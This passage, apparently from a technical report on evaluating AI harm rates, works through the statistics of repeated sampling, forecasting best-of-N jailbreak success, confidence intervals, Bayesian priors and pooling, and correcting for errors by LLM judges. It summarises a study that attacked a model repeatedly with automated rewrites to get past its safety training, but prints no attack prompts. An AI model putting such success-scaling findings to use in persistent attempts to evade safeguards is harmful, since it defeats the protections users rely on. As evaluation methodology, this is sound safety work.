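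If she labels $K$ responses to a randomly chosen prompt, the probability that exactly $j$ of them are harmful is

$$P(j \text{ harmful}) = \binom{K}{j}\,E\!\left[p^j(1-p)^{K-j}\right].$$

With $K$ labels per prompt, the probability of each possible count of harmful labels is a polynomial in the prompt's harm probability $p$, with no power above $p^K$. Averaged over prompts, these probabilities depend only on the first $K$ moments of $p$, so two populations of prompts with the same first $K$ moments give the same probabilities for every count. Labelling more prompts makes the estimates of those moments more precise but cannot distinguish the two populations.

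Statisticians call a count of this kind a binomial mixture. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that they have often regarded such mixtures as unidentifiable for this reason, and that they usually get around the problem by assuming that the rates follow a beta distribution or take only a few distinct values. The second assumption helps only if there are enough responses per prompt. If the prompts fall into two groups, each with its own rate, there are three unknowns: the two rates and the share of prompts in one of the groups. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) points out that two trials supply only two independent equations, because the probabilities of zero, one and two successes must add up to 1. In general, $G$ groups have $2G-1$ unknowns, so the evaluator needs at least $2G-1$ responses per prompt, which is three for two groups and five for three groups.

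The missing moments can matter a great deal. For example, suppose two more populations both have an overall harm rate of 5%. In population A, 10% of prompts have a harm rate of 50% and the rest have a rate of zero. In population B, 3% of prompts have a rate of about 90.3% and the rest have a rate of about 2.4%.

| For a randomly chosen prompt | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in one response | 5% | 5% |
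| Chance of harm in both of two responses | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of harm in all of three responses | 1.25% | 2.2% |
| Chance of any harm in 1,000 responses | 10% | almost 100% |

An evaluator with two responses per prompt cannot distinguish populations A and B. With three, she could distinguish them only by testing a great many prompts, because among 100 prompts she should expect all three responses to be harmful for about one prompt in A and two in B. Yet if users repeat each request a thousand times, nine tenths of the prompts in A will produce no harmful responses, while almost every prompt in B will produce at least one.

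The last row is so different because the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 is

$$1 - E\!\left[(1-p)^{1000}\right],$$

which depends on every moment up to the thousandth. If she knew the first two moments exactly, she could say only that this chance was between 10% and almost 100%. She could find limits of this kind by computer. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes a method that estimates the moments from the outcomes and then searches for a distribution that matches them, typically with a linear program (a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints). The same kind of program can search for the matching distributions with the lowest and highest chance of harm.

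A fitted curve gives a single answer because its assumed shape determines the missing moments. The beta curve with the same first two moments as A and B has parameters of about 0.056 and 1.056, and it gives a 34% chance of harm in 1,000 responses. That is more than three times the correct value for A and about a third of the correct value for B.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

The error from a fitted curve depends on how closely real per-prompt rates resemble it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested the beta curve on 159 harmful requests. They attempted each request repeatedly, using automated methods to get around the model's safety training, and forecast how many requests would succeed at least once with more attempts.

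Their estimator has two stages. It begins with the number of harmful responses to each request in $n$ attempts, and finds the beta parameters $a$ and $b$ that make all these counts most probable. Under a beta curve, the chance that a request has drawn no harm after $N$ attempts is

$$E\!\left[(1-p)^N\right] = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

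where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large $N$, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls as a power of $N$. The power is $a$, the parameter that governs how many requests have rates close to zero.

In the second stage, the version that did best starts from the share of requests that had actually succeeded by attempt $n$, written $S_n$, and uses the curve only to extend it:

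$$\hat S_N = 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat a}$$

If 60% of requests had succeeded within 100 attempts and $\hat a$ was 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be $1-0.4\times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 84%.

Feng and colleagues used the beta method to make 12 such forecasts, covering three ways of rewriting the requests, two models and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, the forecasts for 1,000 attempts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. The largest error was 6.05 points, when the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. A simpler method missed by 12.04 points on average. It used each request's observed rate as its true rate, giving a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of succeeding later. The beta method's average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200.

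This is good evidence that the beta curve can extend a test about tenfold when harm is common. But the true figures in those 12 cases ranged from 72% to 100%. If only 1% of requests ever succeeded, an average error of 1.66 points would be larger than the true figure. When harm is rare, most requests produce no harmful response during the test, and the forecast depends on the fit near zero, which rests on very few counts. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted parameters may change with the chosen set of requests.

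### No harmful responses in 300 labels

A curve is hardest to fit when a test finds no harmful responses. Suppose an evaluator sends 30 prompts ten times each and all 300 responses are harmless. Her 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of this result.

If all prompts have the same rate $r$, the labels are 300 independent trials:

$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.99\%$$

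If each prompt always or never draws harm, the nine extra responses per prompt add nothing and she has 30 trials:

$$(1-r)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 9.5\%$$

The bound differs almost tenfold, and she has no reason from her labels to prefer the lower figure. The variance estimators from the previous section give zero for both parts on a clean test, so the intraclass correlation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If she assumes a beta curve and a value for the correlation, the bound is about 1.4% for a correlation of 0.1 and 3.4% for a correlation of 0.5.

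The 9.5% bound holds for any distribution of rates across prompts. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, $(1-p)^{10}$ is no larger than $1-p$, so ten clean responses to a prompt are never more likely than one. The chance of a clean test is therefore at most $(1-r)^{30}$. An evaluator can report 9.5% without assuming anything about the prompts, but reporting 1% requires assuming that they hardly differ.

She could justify the 1% bound without that assumption in two ways. First, she could limit her claim to the average rate on these 30 prompts. The bound then holds however unevenly harm is distributed among them, because for a given average, a clean test is most likely when all the rates are equal. Second, she could have sent 300 different prompts once each. The labels would then have been independent draws from the population, and a clean result would have given a 1% bound on the population's rate.

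### Intervals that miss too often

Many published evaluations use an interval that fails completely in this case. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, relying on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve:

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

When the evaluator sees no harm, the estimated harm rate $\hat r$ and the width of its central limit theorem (CLT) interval are both zero, as though she had proved the model safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this as one reason not to use CLT intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

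One simulation study measured coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true rate. It drew 100 true rates between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely, and generated 200 tests at each rate for each of four test sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval from a flat prior came close to the right coverage even in small tests, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

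The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over rates that are mostly far from zero, and the shortfall is larger for low harm rates. With 100 independent labels and a true rate of 5%, direct calculation gives the bell-curve interval a coverage of about 88%. If the true rate is 1%, coverage drops to about 63%, mainly because 37% of such tests find no harm and produce an interval of zero width.

Intervals from small tests are even less reliable when the questions are related. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests in which questions came in groups with different success rates. In small tests, neither the ordinary bell-curve interval nor Miller's correction for groups had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate had the right coverage at every test size. The simulation favoured that model, because the data came from the same model and priors it assumed.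 Under those priors, groups also tend to differ a great deal, with a median intraclass correlation of about 0.59.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied school mathematics problems built from templates, each with many variants that use different names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

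Bootstrapping whole templates raised coverage to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Qiu bootstrapped whole software repositories on a set of coding tasks. The resulting intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one, because a test confined to one source contains no information about how sources differ.

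Qiu proposes taking that information from other data. For mathematics, a pilot on 15 other questions gave an intraclass correlation of 0.74, which implies intervals $\sqrt{1+9\times 0.74} \approx 2.8$ times as wide for ten variants per template. Widening the intervals in this way brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for the average score. For the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests that the pilot data may have been too noisy for this measure and that the widening formula may leave out parts of the sampling design.

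An evaluator could use the correlation from earlier models tested on many prompts, but would have to assume that the new model resembles them. Among 129 coding systems in Qiu's data, the share of variance that lay between repositories mostly ranged from 0.7% to 7.3%, so even systems doing the same tasks can differ considerably.

### Three priors on the same labels

A Bayesian evaluator brings in outside information through her prior, and with few labels the choice can matter a lot. Take the 300 clean labels again, with three priors on the harm rate. One is flat. Another is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. The last is Beta(1, 99), the belief of someone who started from a flat prior and then saw 98 harmless responses from an earlier model, each to a different prompt. These are the 95% upper limits after the test:

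| Prior on the harm rate | If all prompts are alike | If each prompt always or never draws harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.99% | 9.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.64% | 6.2% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.75% | 2.3% |

If all prompts have the same harm rate, the choice of prior changes the limit by a factor of about 1.5. If each prompt produces harm either always or never, the choice changes the limit by a factor of four, because the test then contains only 30 independent results, which the 98 from the earlier model outweigh. Someone who reports 2.3% is relying mostly on the earlier model's results.

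The evaluator might also be unsure which column applies. If she gives the two cases even odds and puts a flat prior on the harm rate in each, the clean test raises the probability of the all-or-nothing case to 91%, and her upper limit is 8.9%. The probability rises even though she has seen nothing to suggest that prompts are all-or-nothing, because a flat prior makes a fairly high harm rate likely, and 30 trials are then more likely than 300 to all come out clean.

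Priors that look cautious can also be badly wrong. The method that Hariri and colleagues recommend for mathematics problems gives each problem its own flat prior. With ten harmless responses to each of 30 prompts, this method would estimate a harm rate of $1/12$, or 8.3%, for each prompt and for the average. The 95% interval for the average would run from roughly 6% to 11%, entirely above the 1% bound that holds for these 30 prompts however their harm rates are distributed. This happens because 30 independent flat priors together imply a strong prior on the average, centered near 50% with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points.

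A flat prior can also raise the estimated failure rate on real responses. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 responses to each prompt to test whether models recommend JavaScript packages that do not exist. For one small model, Mamba-2.8B, the observed failure rate was 4%. A flat prior for every prompt raised the estimate to 7%, with an interval from 6% to 9%. This is close to the expected 7.4%, since the prior in effect adds one failure and one success to every 25 responses, which turns $1/25$ into $2/27$.

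### Partial pooling

Giving each prompt a separate prior ignores what the other prompts reveal about it, and giving all prompts one rate ignores the differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the data help to decide how similar the rates are. It works for single prompts, but it is easier to follow with topics, such as fraud or weapons, each covered by several prompts with one response each:

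1. The evaluator treats each topic's harm rate as a draw from a common beta curve with mean $m$ and strength $s$. A large $s$ means that topics have similar rates.
2. She uses the counts from all topics to find which values of $m$ and $s$ fit well.
3. For each topic, she takes the fitted curve as the prior and adds the topic's own harmful and harmless labels to it.
4. Since several pairs of $m$ and $s$ usually fit, she repeats the calculation for each plausible pair and averages the results, giving more weight to pairs that fit better.

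For a topic with $h$ harmful labels among $n$, the third step gives

$$\frac{sm+h}{s+n} = \frac{n}{n+s}\cdot\frac{h}{n} + \frac{s}{n+s}\cdot m,$$

which is a weighted average of the topic's own rate and the common mean. A topic with few labels moves most of the way to the mean, and one with many labels stays near its own result.

Suppose the common mean is 4% and three of 20 labels on fraud are harmful, an observed rate of 15%. If $s$ is 50, the pooled estimate is 7.1%. With 30 harmful labels in 200, the same observed rate, it would be 12.8%. Pooling protects the evaluator from reading too much into three unlucky responses, but the result depends heavily on $s$. With 20 labels, the estimate is 12.8% if $s$ is 5 and 4.4% if $s$ is 500. The labels do little to narrow down $s$ when there are only a few topics and a handful of harmful responses, and almost nothing when there are no harmful responses,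 so the prior on $s$ largely determines the estimate.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built software for partial pooling. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a general framework for evaluations with several levels, such as repeated attempts within questions and questions within subjects. The paper's main examples use a bell curve on the log-odds of each group's success rate, instead of a beta curve. NIST's mixed model also uses a bell curve this way, but the *HiBayES* examples add a prior on every parameter, including the spread between groups.

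The approach helps when labels are scarce because it can estimate groups of very different sizes together and carry the uncertainty at each level through to the final interval. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for tests with fewer than 20 results per group, where they consider the usual methods unreliable. It also lets evaluators compare statistical models by how well each should predict new data. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, agents succeeded at most tasks on either all of about ten attempts or none. A beta-binomial model, which allows for this pattern, fitted the results better than a model that did not. If responses to the same prompt mostly received the same harm label, a test with ten responses per prompt would likewise be closer to the 9.5% bound than to the 1% bound.

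Pooling relies on assumptions that are easy to miss. In two of their three worked examples, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between subjects a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which puts 95% of its probability on spreads below 0.2. In a test with an average harm rate of 5%, a topic 0.1 above the average in log-odds has a rate of 5.5%, so using this prior amounts to assuming that topics have almost the same rate. If a topic in that test had three harmful responses in 20, its pooled estimate would be about 5.1% with a spread of 0.1. It would be about 7.2% with a spread of 0.5, which is the scale of the prior they use for individual tasks in the GAIA example.

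The narrow prior had little effect on the estimates in the published examples because they used so much data. One compares 1,257 coding answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 6,768 answers to reasoning questions, and its estimates of 47% and 84% are close to the plain averages. With 20 labels per topic, the prior would outweigh the data. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating from the priors before fitting anything, to check whether they imply sensible results. This check would show that the narrow prior rules out large differences between topics.

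One of their rules for comparing models is unsafe with few labels. They treat two models as performing equally if the narrower of the two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. If the evaluators' earlier results, 0 harmful responses in 98 and 9 in 998, came from two different models, the second interval would lie inside the first and the models would count as performing equally. But there is a 13.5% chance that the first model's harm rate is above 2%, and its interval is wide only because so few of its responses were labeled.

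### Grouping prompts by meaning

Partial pooling requires the evaluator to specify which prompts belong together. Benchmarks often come with categories, but prompts within a category can still be near-copies of each other. Llewellyn and colleagues group prompts automatically by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then merging the closest prompts into clusters. The number of clusters is unknown, so the method tries many values and gives more weight to those that fit the results better.

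The method treats all prompts in a cluster as sharing one success rate, with a flat prior on that rate. The overall score is the plain average of the cluster rates. Llewellyn and colleagues tested this method on four sets of adversarial prompts and two small open models, with 25 responses to each prompt. It reduced the average error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the clusters. They also found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

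The gain from clustering depends on similar prompts having similar rates, which is doubtful for harm. Angell and colleagues found that rewordings of the same request often had harm rates several orders of magnitude apart, although an embedding would probably have placed them in one cluster. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting rates vary within a cluster as a future extension.

Averaging the clusters equally also changes the target quantity. A cluster of 50 near-copies counts for as much as a single unusual prompt, which makes sense if the copies are an accident of how someone built the benchmark, but not if users really do send that kind of request 50 times as often. (HiBayES has a similar effect in the coding and reasoning example, where its overall estimate lies midway between the two subjects, while the plain average over all questions would be about 78%.)

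The intervals leave out some of this uncertainty. On one prompt set, Mamba-2.8B had a plain average of 31%. The clustered estimate was 26% with one kind of embedding, with an interval of 24% to 28%. It was 20% when people assigned the clusters by hand, with an interval too narrow to show at two decimal places. These two intervals do not overlap, so the choice of clusters mattered more than anything the intervals measured. Both are also narrower than the usual interval of 22% to 40%, even though the method is supposed to correct for having too few independent prompts. They are narrower because the score averages only the clusters in the test. In the terms of the previous section, they are intervals for a fixed set, and an evaluator interested in new kinds of prompts would need wider ones.

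### One prior or a range of priors

Since these choices can outweigh the labels, an evaluator might prefer not to commit to a single prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, HIP-LLM, that reports results for a range of priors. It organises tasks into domains and subdomains, with partial pooling among the subdomains of each domain. The user specifies an interval for each parameter of the priors, and the method finds the lowest and highest posterior probability that any combination of values within those intervals can produce.

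They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. Instead of one beta prior, they allow every Beta($a$, $b$) in which both parameters are between 1 and 3. The posterior mean is $(3+a)/(10+a+b)$, so it ranges from $4/14$, or 0.29, to $6/14$, or 0.43. (The paper gives a narrower range of 0.31 to 0.38, which does not match its own priors.)

The method also weights each kind of task by how often users perform it, and it can estimate the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. That estimate is rather sensitive to the prior. After 300 clean labels, and assuming all prompts are alike, the probability that the next 1,000 responses will all be harmless is 23% under the flat prior, 29% under Beta(1, 99) and 48% under Beta(0.5, 0.5). The upper limits on the rate under the same three priors were all below 1%, so whether the prior matters depends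 partly on whether the evaluator wants an upper limit or a forecast.

A range shows how much of a result comes from the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues present this as an advance on HiBayES. They describe the priors in HiBayES as uniform, but its equations contain the narrow priors discussed above. An evaluator who had run HiBayES with a range of scales for the spread between topics would have seen the estimate for her unlucky topic move from 5.1% to 7.2% and known to be careful with it.

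But a range of priors is also a choice, and an assessor can easily choose a wider one than she intended. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor believes that a model's reliability is between 80% and 90%, with a confidence worth 30 to 100 earlier observations. The method translates this into one beta parameter between 24 and 90 and another between 3 and 20, then allows every combination of the two. These combinations include Beta(24, 20), which has a mean of 55%, and Beta(90, 3), which has a mean of 97%. Both means fall outside the range she gave. If she widens the intervals enough to include very confident priors, 300 labels will hardly narrow the range at all.

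A range also doesn't show which of its values are more plausible, so someone deciding whether to release a model needs a further rule, such as acting on the worst case. A single prior avoids this problem and makes good use of evidence from earlier models, but readers cannot tell from the result how much the prior contributed. For most harm tests, a reasonable compromise is to calculate the result under a few specific priors, give the evidence for each, and keep the assumption about how prompts differ separate from the prior on the rate. In the 300-label example, that assumption mattered more than the choice among the three priors.

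A larger test makes the choice of prior unimportant only if some responses are labeled harmful. After 3,000 clean labels on 3,000 different prompts, the upper limit is 0.100% under the flat prior and 0.064% under Beta(0.5, 0.5), the same ratio as with 300 labels. If 30 of the 3,000 responses were labeled harmful, the three priors would give estimates of 1.03%, 1.02% and 1.00%.

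## Errors and disagreement in the harm labels

The calculations so far have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes, and when harm is rare the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a model never responds harmfully, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. Among 3,000 responses, the judge would label about thirty as harmful, and the estimated harm rate would be about 1% instead of zero.

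### Wrong, inconsistent and contested labels

A judge can make systematic errors. For example, it might flag every answer that names an explosive, including answers fit for a school textbook, and asking it again would produce the same wrong labels. The evaluator doesn't know how often the judge makes such errors, but she can find out by having people check a sample of its labels, so her uncertainty is epistemic.

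A judge can also give different labels to the same response. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1 when choosing the better of two answers. Harm labels can be more consistent. The judge that Latif and colleagues used gave nearly 99% of responses the same label five times in a row. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), Feng, Shen and colleagues treat the true label as a fixed property of the response and the judge's label as random. Uncertainty about the judge's next label is then partly aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether the response is harmful is epistemic.

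Labeling each response several times and taking the majority reduces a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. If it flags the same 2% every time, the majority of three labels is also wrong for 2% of them. If each harmless response instead has an independent 2% chance of being flagged each time, the majority is wrong for only about 0.12%.

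People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Two doctors may label the same answer about drug doses differently because one objects to any dosing advice and the other objects only to advice that helps someone misuse the drug. More evidence would not show either of them to be wrong. The harm rate is undefined until the evaluator chooses a definition of harm.

Errors matter most when a test counts prompts that draw at least one harmful response. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors were random, it would flag 63% of safe prompts at least once in 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues found that only 17.9% of prompts drew a flagged response from Olmo-3-7B, so their judge must have made fewer such errors on this model's responses.

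### Correcting for known errors

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. If the true harm rate is $r$, the flagged rate $f$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$f = r\,Se + (1-r)(1-Sp) = (1-Sp) + r\,(Se+Sp-1)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the correction:

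$$r = \frac{f+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of responses and has a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is 98%, the corrected harm rate is

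$$\frac{0.03+0.98-1}{0.90+0.98-1} = \frac{0.01}{0.88} \approx 1.1\%.$$

The corrected rate is 2.2% if the specificity is 99%, and zero if it is 97%, because false alarms alone would then account for every flag. A specificity of 96% would give a rate of about −1.2%, which is impossible, so either that specificity is wrong or, by chance, the sample had fewer false alarms than expected.

Sensitivity affects the corrected rate far less here than specificity does. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 70%, with specificity at 98%, raises the corrected rate only from 1.1% to 1.5%. When errors are small, an error in specificity changes the corrected rate $(1-r)/r$ times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, or about 87 times as much at a harm rate $r$ of 1.1%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the same ratio for a more elaborate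 estimator and conclude that knowing the false-alarm rate accurately is especially important for modern models, which seldom fail.

Without a correction, the flagged rate overstates harm when harm is rare and understates it when harm is common. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, false positives and false negatives cancel at a harm rate of one in six. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same sensitivity but only 70% specificity. Intervals based on its raw labels almost never contained the true harm rate, except near the rate at which that judge's errors cancel. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

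### When specificity is also an estimate

An evaluator rarely knows a judge's error rates exactly. She estimates them from a calibration set, meaning responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose people identify 200 harmless responses and the judge flags four of them. The estimated specificity is 98%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98\times 0.02}{200}} \approx 0.0099,$$

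or about one percentage point. After the correction, this becomes a standard error of about 1.1 points on a harm rate of 1.1%.

Labelling more responses with the judge does not reduce this part of the error. If the judge labels $n$ responses, and the calibration set has $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful ones, the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues give is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-r)^2\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + r^2\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right].$$

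Only the first term contains $n$. With 200 harmless and 50 harmful responses in the calibration set, the standard error is 1.27 points after 1,000 machine labels, 1.13 after 10,000, and about 1.11 with unlimited machine labels. These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough here because the specificity is estimated from only four false alarms. A Clopper-Pearson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.7%, even if the flagged rate and sensitivity were known exactly.

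(The formula also treats the responses as independent. If they share a few prompts, the two-level variance formula applies to the calibration set as well.)

Feng, Shen and colleagues show how this affects a pass-or-fail test. Their method converts a limit on the harm rate into a limit on the flagged rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 3%, and the test must have at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is exactly 3%. The judge in the example would flag 4.64% of that model's responses. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates and had 10,000 machine labels, a model would pass with a flagged rate below 4.3%. With error rates estimated from the same 200 harmless and 50 harmful responses, the flagged rate would have to be below about 3.0%. To have an even chance of passing, a model would then need a true harm rate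 of about 1.1% rather than 2.6%. They call the loss of power from estimating the error rates the oracle gap.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For a harm rate it works as follows:

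1. The judge labels a large set of responses, and the evaluator calculates the flagged rate $f$.
2. People label a separate random sample of $m$ responses from the same population, which the judge labels as well.
3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average excess on that sample from $f$.

If $j_i$ is the judge's label and $h_i$ the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat r = f - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(j_i-h_i).$$

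Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of the large set. In a sample of 2,000 responses, it flags 64 (3.2%), and people find 24 harmful (1.2%). The judge's rate in the sample exceeds the human rate by 2.0 percentage points, and subtracting this from 3.0% gives an estimate of 1.0%. The estimate is lower than the human figure because the judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the large set, which suggests that the sample also contained a larger share of harmful responses.

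The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, and *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed in a separate study that its intervals have the right coverage, unlike those of an earlier method. But a poor judge can make the intervals wider than human labels alone would. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), addresses this by adjusting how much the judge counts. With $\bar h$ and $\bar j$ for the average human and machine labels in the sample, it becomes

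$$\hat r = \bar h + \lambda\,(f-\bar j).$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when machine labels are unlimited, the best weight $\lambda$ is the probability that a flagged response is harmful minus the probability that an unflagged one is. In the example, most flags are false alarms, so the best weight is only about 0.34, and the estimate becomes 1.13%.

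How much the machine labels help depends on the squared correlation between human and machine labels:

$$\rho_{hj}^2 = \frac{(Se+Sp-1)^2\,r(1-r)}{f(1-f)}$$

Shen and colleagues show that with unlimited machine labels and the best weight, the variance is $1-\rho_{hj}^2$ times what it would be with human labels alone. When the harm rate is 50%, the judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.78, and adding its labels reduces the variance as much as having about 4.5 times as many human labels. When the rate is 1.1%, the squared correlation drops to 0.30 and the equivalent increase is only about 1.4 times. The correlation drops because nearly all the responses are now harmless and the judge's false alarms outnumber its correct flags, even though it recognises harm as well as before.

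Here are the approximate standard errors for 2,000 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited machine labels, in percentage points:

| Method | Harm rate 1.1% | Harm rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.24 | 1.12 |
| Correction formula | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| PPI++ | 0.20 | 0.53 |

At the low rate, the correction formula gives a noisier estimate than the human labels alone. The 2,000 human labels would include about 23 harmful responses, and counting them directly is less noisy than estimating the judge's specificity from about 40 false alarms and then correcting for it. With this judge, the formula beats human labels alone only when the harm rate is above about 2.9%. Raising the judge's specificity to 99.9% would help considerably, increasing the squared correlation at the low rate from 0.30 to 0.82.

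### Measured gains

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, describe the benefit of machine labels as an increase in the effective number of human labels, though the increase can be small. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with two OpenAI models as judges and human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 for the correction formula. Intervals from the raw machine labels were unreliable and in some cases never contained the true value.

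PPI++ was clearly the better of the two, but the judges seem to have added little. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that on data from the same website, Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the correction formula to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

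These experiments concern preferences, which are hard to judge and split fairly evenly. Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca-7B, an old open model, gave unsafe responses on the SafeRLHF dataset, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Their method fits the harm rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate together to all the labels, but keeps the judge's error rates within 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the human-labelled sample. This prevents a few unrepresentative human labels from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates.

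The constraint reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, which is equivalent to adding roughly 10% more human labels. When human labels were scarce, grouping responses by the judge's confidence and doing the calculation separately for each group reduced the error by more than 30%. If the constraints exclude the true error rates, they can introduce a bias that more data might not remove, so the method is most attractive when human labels are few. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) is more cautious and returns to human labels when the judge turns out to be inaccurate.

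### Error rates from another test

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled responses to represent the population of interest. Suppose people check the judge only on jailbreaks, where the harm rate is 50%. With the sensitivity and specificity in the example, the judge flags 46% of those responses, four points too few. If the evaluator adds these four points to a flagged rate of 3% on ordinary traffic, she estimates a harm rate of 7% when the true rate is 1.1%.

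The correction formula would still give 1.1% if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its larger variance. With this formula, an evaluator can collect a calibration set with plenty of harmful responses and reuse it in later tests. For prediction-powered inference, she can also give some responses, such as flagged ones, a higher chance of entering the random sample, as long as she records each response's chance of selection and weights the human labels accordingly.

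However, stable error rates are a strong assumption. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a Gemma model judge answers to biology questions from two other models. Youden's $J$ was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Using one model's calibration for both can reverse a comparison, as it did in one of Fiedler's tests.

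The same thing could easily happen with harm labels. Suppose model A has a harm rate of 2% and model B has a rate of 1%, but the judge more often mislabels B's cautious discussions of dangerous topics as harmful, so its specificity is 98% for A and 96% for B. With 90% sensitivity for both, the judge flags 3.8% of A's responses and 4.9% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 2.0% for A and 3.3% for B. The correction still makes the safer model look more harmful, and it slightly widens the gap. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing a calibration, but this requires much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid.

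Evaluators also cannot safely remove a supposed bias without human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that correcting judges for a preference for longer texts made their rankings worse on a set of news summaries, because people also rated the longer summaries more highly.

### How much depends on the choice of judge

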